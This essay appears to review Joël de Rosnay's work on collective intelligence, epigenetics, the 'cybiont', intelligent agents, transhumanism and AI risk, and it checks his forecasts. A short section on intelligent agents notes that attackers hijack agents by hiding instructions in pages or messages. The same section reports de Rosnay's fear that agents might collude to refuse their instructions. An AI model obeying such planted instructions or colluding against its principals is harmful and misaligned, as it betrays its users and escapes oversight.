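When Revelli defended his thesis in July 2007, he told his examiners that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had convinced him that every citizen must be a responsible producer of information, and that users should check one another's reliability. The examiners passed him with unanimous congratulations but had reservations. Jacques Perriault had long distrusted the idea of collective intelligence because people asserted it more often than they demonstrated it, though Revelli's work had begun to change his mind. Laurence Favier pointed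 out that Revelli had surveyed professionals, so he could not show whether ordinary people had adopted these methods.

AgoraVox's coverage of the same attacks later showed how weak mutual checking could be. In July 2011 the site was carrying an article whose title described a deepening "mystery" around 11 September. Below it, a reader, citoyenrené (2011), listed people who wanted a new inquiry. Federal investigators had explained years earlier how the aircraft impacts and the fires brought down the twin towers. This one article doesn't establish how often mutual checking failed.

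*Survival is Success* (Bruno and Nielsen, 2012) includes AgoraVox among its French case studies, along with Rue89 and Mediapart, both founded by professional journalists. AgoraVox is still online, but Mediapart has done far more to rival the established press. Mediapart charges its readers and pays its reporters, and its investigation of a secret Swiss bank account led to the resignation of the budget minister, Jérôme Cahuzac, in 2013. It benefited from the cheap distribution that de Rosnay and Revelli had described, but relied on professionals for its reporting.

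### Epigenetics and daily habits

In *La Symphonie du vivant* (2018), de Rosnay returned to biology to write about epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that do not alter the DNA sequence and can persist when cells divide. A nerve cell and a liver cell contain the same DNA, but each keeps a different set of genes active. Cells do this partly by attaching small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the DNA, which often silences a nearby gene. They also change how tightly the DNA winds around the proteins that package it.

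UP' Magazine's *La symphonie du vivant* summarises de Rosnay's message that food, exercise, resistance to stress and way of life activate or inhibit some of a person's genes, so the reader is like the conductor of a symphony. De Rosnay extends the idea to society, which people can also influence by how they behave. He had explained epigenetics to doctors in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Biotechnologies le grand atelier de l'infiniment petit*, where he called it a candidate for a Nobel Prize in the coming decades. The 2024 prize in medicine went to Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun for discovering microRNA, a related means by which cells control their genes.

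Exercise is de Rosnay's strongest case. In 2014 Malene Lindholm and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm reported on 23 volunteers who had trained one leg for three months and rested the other. Both legs had the same genes and diet, so training was the most likely cause of any difference between them. Methylation had changed at nearly 5,000 sites in the trained muscle. Smoking also leaves methylation marks in the blood, most of which fade within about five years of quitting.

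These findings support the claim that habits affect gene activity, but they don't make anyone the conductor of their genes, because nobody can choose which genes a run or a salad will affect. A change in methylation doesn't in itself improve health, and many diet studies compare people who also differ in other ways. Doctors already knew from studies of disease and death that exercise is good for the heart. Epigenetics may help explain why, but so far it adds little to the advice. Habits also cannot remove an inherited mutation, such as the one that causes Huntington's disease.

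Vaillant (2024), in *Life as a Puzzle*, is wary of bestsellers that present epigenetics as overturning genetics. De Rosnay's main point doesn't depend on that claim, since cells need genes to make the enzymes that attach and remove epigenetic tags. His reading list, the *Bibliographie* of Biotics, is a greater worry. It includes George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, a classic of evolutionary theory, alongside a ketogenic cookbook and a book in which Laurent Schwartz promises a simple, non-toxic treatment for cancer. Large clinical trials have not shown that such a treatment works. De Rosnay may not endorse everything he lists, but a lay reader could easily assume that he does.

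The book sold more than 25,000 copies, and publishers in Spain, Italy, Brazil and Germany bought the rights, according to 2 Seas Agency's *The Symphony of the Living World*. Crossroads to the Future calls it his last book, but its list stops in 2018, so he may have written another since.

### Prizes and honours

Most of de Rosnay's honours are for explaining science and technology. The Academy of Moral and Political Sciences gave *Le Macroscope* a prize. *Branchez-vous* (1984), a book on personal computers that he wrote with Stella, won an award for popular writing on computing. In 1990 he received the Academy of Sciences' prize for scientific information, which rewards bringing science to the public. The Society for the Encouragement of National Industry gave him its Benjamin Constant prize for the arts of communication in 1994. Acsel, an association for the digital economy, elected him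 digital personality of the year in 2012.

The honour from Mauritius, for research and the environment, is the exception. On 12 March 2018, its national day, Mauritius made him a Grand Commander of the Order of the Star and Key of the Indian Ocean, the order's highest rank. His résumé lists no French state honour, such as the Legion of Honour, but it has other gaps, so this is weak evidence that he has none.

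## Symbiosis with machines: from biotics to artificial intelligence

From 1981 onwards, de Rosnay argued that biology and computing were merging. He first discussed implants and biological chips, then a planet-wide organism of people and networks, then phones and connected clothing, and finally artificial intelligence (AI). His latest traceable statement on AI dates from April 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, so his opinion of generative AI is unknown.

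### Biotics

The word *biotique* is at least a year older than de Rosnay told Logean. In his 2001 article, de Rosnay cites a piece he wrote for *L'Expansion* in May 1981 with the word in its title. In biotics, engineers put electronics into living bodies and try to build electronics out of living material.

His best example of the first is an implant from Robert Langer's laboratory at MIT. It sits under the skin and holds a drug in tiny reservoirs, each sealed with a thin gold membrane. A weak electric current opens a membrane and releases the dose. De Rosnay suggested that a biosensor might supply the current, so that the body's condition would set the timing. In 2012 Langer and colleagues reported the first test in people, in which eight women with osteoporosis received a bone-building hormone from such an implant. It worked in seven, but doctors controlled the doses by radio, without a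 biosensor.

At Ohio State University, Mauro Ferrari developed an implant for diabetics that needed no electronics. Insulin-producing cells sat behind a membrane with pores large enough to let glucose in and insulin out, but too small for the antibodies that would otherwise attack the cells.

For the second direction, de Rosnay described a "biotransistor" that Boris Rubinsky and Yong Huang had made at Berkeley. They placed a living cell inside an electronic circuit and applied a current, which opened small holes in the cell's membrane. Current then flowed through the cell, so the researchers could tell when a drug or a gene could enter.

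He was less reliable on DNA computers. In 1994 Leonard Adleman used strands of DNA to find a route through seven towns. De Rosnay reported this as a search for the shortest route, but Adleman was looking for any route that passed through each town once. De Rosnay also expected DNA computers to solve very complex problems in record time, but the amount of DNA they need grows exponentially with the number of towns, and they have never competed with silicon computers.

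De Rosnay rightly saw two animal experiments as first steps towards prostheses for paralysed people. John Chapin's team in Philadelphia had a rat operate a mechanical arm with signals from its brain. Miguel Nicolelis's team at Duke University sent a monkey's brain signals 1,000 kilometres over the internet to move another mechanical arm.

He then concluded that networks would become the nervous system of a superorganism, with human beings as its neurons. His examples do not support this conclusion, because each device serves one patient or one laboratory. An insulin implant, like a syringe, treats a diabetic without making that person part of a planetary organism.

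### The cybiont

The superorganism came from an earlier book, *L'homme symbiotique* (de Rosnay, 1995), which appeared in English as *The Symbiotic Man* in 2000. In it, de Rosnay wrote that the computer had become the macroscope he had imagined twenty years before. He called the superorganism the *cybionte*, or cybiont, from "cybernetics" and "biology". In his 1998 interview with Casalegno, he defined it as a hypothetical model and a useful metaphor for one possible stage in the evolution of matter, life and human society. He said it already existed in a primitive state and would never be finished.

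De Rosnay meant the model as a tool of *prospective*. Its user imagines how people and the cybiont might live together, works back to the choices that would lead there, and corrects the picture as events unfold. To support the model, he also wanted a general theory, *symbionomie*, that would explain how complex systems, from the first molecules of life to anthills and markets, emerge through self-organisation, selection, coevolution and symbiosis.

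In *Homo symbioticus*, a review of the German edition, Resch (1999) describes people as the cybiont's cells, and factories, power plants, markets, roads and communication networks as its organs, nerves and metabolism. The cybiont feeds on carbohydrates, fossil fuels and electricity, and the internet is the embryo of its brain. It is also ill, with global warming as its fever, rubbish dumps as a digestive disease and the hole in the ozone layer as skin cancer. De Rosnay blamed an economy in which firms pay nothing for using up nature or dumping waste. He wanted governments to put a price on ecological damage and to subtract lost natural capital from gross domestic product.

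The economic advice is sensible, but it depends little on the comparison to an organism. The body controls a fever, which often helps it fight an infection, whereas nothing controls global warming in this way.

De Rosnay also became less careful about calling the cybiont a metaphor. In an article for the French news site *L'Obs Le Plus*, de Rosnay (2015) wrote that it "has started living in symbiosis with us" and already monitors the weather, trades shares and manages traffic. Different organisations run those systems for different purposes. He offers no evidence that they act together, which he would need to treat them as one living thing.

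Other writers had similar ideas. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that human minds were forming a layer of thought around the Earth, and that evolution was converging on a final state he called the Omega Point. De Rosnay borrowed the term in 2015, when he described collective intelligence as the ultimate point towards which the universe is heading. That is hard to reconcile with an organism that will never be finished. Resch points to a closer parallel, Gregory Stock's *Metaman*, which also describes people and machines merging into a global superorganism.

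De Rosnay wrote in 2015 that scientists at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels now shared his theory. The institute's director, Francis Heylighen, was already sympathetic to his work and had put *The Macroscope* online. The institute's researchers also study the narrower question of how a network of people and machines can solve problems that none of its members can solve alone. They can investigate this with computer models, whether or not the planet is alive. The cybiont itself has received less attention, but *De l'humain au cybionte*, a thesis at the University of Yaoundé I in Cameroon, uses it to examine how technology is changing what it means to be human.

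### Intelligent agents

De Rosnay described AI most accurately in the 1998 interview. He expected online services and passwords to overwhelm people, who would need "intelligent agents", programs that learn their users' habits and act before being asked. An agent would sort email, follow investments, compare prices across hundreds of catalogues and coordinate with other agents to arrange meetings. Some would work in teams, with permission to buy and negotiate.

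He thought the agents would also be dangerous. An agent that held its employer's secrets could be captured on the network and turned against them. Agents negotiating with one another might organise to refuse their instructions.

Companies now sell agents that do most of this, and attackers do hijack them, often by hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. De Rosnay wrongly expected agents to mutate and evolve like controlled computer viruses. Today's agents run on large language models, which companies train on large amounts of text. He was also describing a popular idea of the 1990s, when AT&T, Motorola and IBM were already working on intelligent messaging.

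### The symbiotic Web

In *2020: Les scénarios du futur*, first published in 2007, de Rosnay looked ahead to "Web 4.0", in which everyday surroundings respond to people. In a March 2011 interview, he explained that a phone would act as a mouse, remote control and scanner, while chips and cameras would recognise voices, gestures and faces. In the next stage, the "symbiotic Web", connected watches, brooches and jacket buttons would exchange information with these surroundings. People would hand over part of their memory to the network, which would depend on them as its neurons.

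His interviewer objected that true symbionts cannot survive apart, and asked whether people would need to disconnect. De Rosnay answered that the symbiosis would be optional, and that people would unplug at certain times and live independently because the brain needs pauses to absorb what it has learned.

Biology supports him here, since only some symbionts depend on each other for survival. The bacteria that supply beans with nitrogen can live in the soil without them, and beans can grow without the bacteria if the soil is rich enough.

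People can lose the option of living offline while each of them still seems free to choose it. Anyone can switch off a phone for an afternoon, but doing without one is much harder once the bank has closed its branches and the employer has moved the staff rota to an app. De Rosnay's reply addresses the need for rest, but he doesn't explain who would keep the offline alternatives open.

### From better tools to generosity

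De Rosnay presented *Je cherche à comprendre* (2016) as a study of the hidden codes of nature, such as the simple rules that produce a shell's shape or a leopard's coat. He also predicted in it an "augmented collective intelligence", meaning that networks and AI would make large groups better at solving problems. His wider goal was what he called "hyperhumanism", a future in which people would become more human and have more time for others, rather than try to become immortal or superintelligent.

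His argument in the 2017 interview has four steps.

1. People use AI to complement their own abilities.
2. They then live in symbiosis with it, through devices in their clothes, on their skin and in their heads.
3. This frees time and opens up parts of the mind that competition and selfishness now inhibit.
4. People cooperate more, and the group becomes more intelligent.

The first step is well supported. De Rosnay gives the example of a young founder who downloads a few apps and becomes a start-up's accountant, promoter and marketing agent. But the founder uses the tools to compete, and seems to have filled the time saved with more jobs.

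The second step concerns how closely people connect to machines. A faster connection may make someone more capable, but it does not obviously affect what that person wants to do.

The third step is the weakest, because time saved by technology often goes elsewhere. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week within a century. Output per hour has risen greatly since then, but most full-time employees still work more than twice that. People also don't necessarily spend their free time on others. Mark Aguiar and colleagues found that American men in their twenties worked fewer hours in the 2010s than a decade earlier and spent much of the extra leisure on computer games.

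Neuroscientists also know of no part of the brain that competition prevents people from using. People compete partly for things that remain scarce however good their tools are, such as a house in a popular street or a senior post, which only one applicant can get even if they all have the same AI.

De Rosnay supports the third and fourth steps with a comparison from biology. He wrote in 2015 that a liver cell is more fully itself in the body than alone in a dish, and that people could likewise become more themselves by joining something larger. But body cells cooperate because they descend from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes. Most of them can pass those genes on only if the whole body reproduces. Even so, some cells multiply at the others' expense, causing cancer. Human beings have no such shared interest, so they need other reasons to cooperate.

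Resch made much the same objection to the 1995 book on economic grounds, arguing that an egoist gains most when everyone else looks after the common good, and that connecting the egoist to a network does not change this. Resch also noted that de Rosnay called for regulation and education, which would be unnecessary if networks made people generous by themselves.

Experiments suggest that the problem Resch described is real, but that he was too pessimistic about solving it. In 2000 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which players could pay into a common pot that benefited everyone. Contributions shrank from round to round, but they rose when players could pay to punish those who gave little. Wikipedia also works largely because its volunteers have rules and administrators who can block anyone who breaks them.

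The order of the last step may also be wrong. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in small groups on a range of tasks. A group's overall score depended less on how intelligent its members were than on how well they read one another's feelings and how evenly they shared the conversation. In those groups, considerate behaviour came before collective intelligence.

### Against transhumanism

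Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and sometimes death. De Rosnay called their project elitist, because only the rich could afford the changes. He called it egotistical, because everything that comes from nature must return to it, and narcissistic, because people who refused to die would fight the young for resources and power.

The worry about cost is fair, but it applies equally to the brain implants he himself favoured. James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that governments should make such technologies available to everyone. The appeal to nature is too broad, since it would also count against vaccines. The worry about the generations is stronger, especially where older people hold most of the property and senior posts.

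De Rosnay also saw transhumanism as concerned only with individuals, but Julian Huxley, whom he credited with coining the word in 1957, wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole. Huxley also wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book. De Rosnay's hyperhumanism, with its "virtual immortality" through shared knowledge, is closer to Huxley's transhumanism than he acknowledged.

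### Hawking, Gates and the danger of AI

By 2015, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all warned publicly about AI. De Rosnay replied that they were comparing machines, which improve exponentially, with the slow biological evolution of the brain. He thought they should consider the brain together with its networks and AI, because that combination is also improving exponentially.

This doesn't answer Hawking's warning that people would end up as the minor partner. Suppose people contribute 100 units of problem-solving ability and machines contribute 1, and the machines' contribution doubles every year. After ten years the machines contribute 1,024 units, for a total of 1,124. The combination is about eleven times as capable as before, but the human share has fallen from 99% to 9%.

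De Rosnay also said that AI was still undeveloped and far from having feelings, intuition or the physical means to threaten anyone. That reassurance no longer holds, because AI systems can now outdo most people at many kinds of intellectual work. The main danger never depended on feelings, since a machine could do great harm by pursuing the wrong goal very well.

The two sides were closer than they sounded. De Rosnay's optimism depended on humanity keeping worldwide control of AI, which Hawking doubted it could do. Gates expected AI to be useful for some decades before it became intelligent enough to worry about. De Rosnay told Logean that people had always feared new machines, from the loom to the computer. That history explains why the fear is common, but doesn't show that the fear is mistaken this time.

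### His own worries and remedies

In 2011 de Rosnay said that the greatest risk of the symbiotic Web was information travelling from the outside world into the brain. Someone might alter how a person's brain works without the person noticing, for example by triggering hormones that make them feel content during a negotiation or an interrogation. He thought that secret services were working on this. His concern has some basis, because electrodes that doctors implant to treat Parkinson's disease can change a patient's mood or weaken self-control. But those patients have agreed to surgery, and doing the same to an unsuspecting person remains speculation.

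He also feared that the planetary organism might become a Big Brother, or a parasite that destroyed humanity. In his view, technology was advancing faster than people could control it, and they had not learned to regulate complex systems democratically. He hoped that digital tools would help, but called this a wish, not yet a reality. When his interviewer suggested a public debate or even a moratorium, de Rosnay called for large international debates that would include charities and developing countries, but did not take up the idea of a moratorium.

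By 2017 his main worry, he told Logean, was that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft were building monopolies on people's health data and invading their most intimate privacy. But he also praised such firms for giving patients information faster than the medical profession did. In 2019 Microsoft closed HealthVault, the health-record service he had in mind. In 2021 Google bought Fitbit, which makes devices that record heart rate and sleep.

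He thought governments were too hierarchical to stop these firms, and he put his hopes in "co-regulation" by citizens who organise online. *Inventons une cyberdémocratie pour accompagner la civilisation du numérique*, an article he co-wrote, likewise argues that the French should move from relations of power to relations of exchange and empathy. It says that online campaigns have already stopped some companies and exposed crooked politicians, but it doesn't say who would set the rules or punish anyone who broke them.

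He had given a better answer in 1998, when he returned to his fear of instant electronic polls from *The Macroscope* and added that elected representatives protect society from sudden swings by slowing things down. Later events support that view. Max Schrems, an ordinary citizen who was an Austrian law student when he began, twice defeated agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States, but he needed Europe's highest court to strike them down. The French state also did better than de Rosnay expected. In 2017 he complained that it had failed for twenty years to introduce an electronic patient record, but in 2022 it began opening one for everyone who did not object.

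### How the forecasts turned out

De Rosnay's one precise numerical prediction was close. He said in 2011 that 3.5 billion smartphones would be connected by 2015, and the equipment maker Ericsson counted about 3.4 billion smartphone subscriptions at the end of 2015. The number of smartphone owners was lower, since some people had several subscriptions.

He also said that travellers in Russia or China would soon be able to point a phone at a sign and read it in their own language, which they now can. An American company had released an app that did this for English and Spanish in December 2010, three months before the interview, so he was extending an existing technology. He also predicted that voters would point their phones at election posters to watch the candidates talk. Codes on posters are now fairly common, but French candidates still put up paper posters on boards.

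De Rosnay was half right about brain implants. Neuralink, which Musk had just announced when Logean met de Rosnay, put its first implant into a person in January 2024. The man, who was paralysed, used it to move a cursor by thought. Another team had done much the same in 2004. But de Rosnay also expected implants to let people learn complex tasks instantly, as if they had downloaded an app. No implant does that, and nobody knows enough about how the brain stores skills to write one in.

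De Rosnay was sure that AI would not replace doctors. He thought those who used it well would become "augmented doctors", with a full view of the patient's file before the appointment and more time to talk. Logean had asked him about Watson, IBM's diagnostic system. Watson proved a disappointment, and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022. Later systems are much better. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reported that the company's system was right in 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

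Doctors still have their jobs, so the forecast holds so far. But Microsoft tested the AI and physicians separately, so its study cannot show whether an augmented doctor does better than either one alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues tested the combination in 2024, with 50 physicians and the older model GPT-4. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone did better than both groups. Access to a good system was evidently not enough, which supports de Rosnay's complaint that medical schools teach students to memorise facts rather than to find and connect information.
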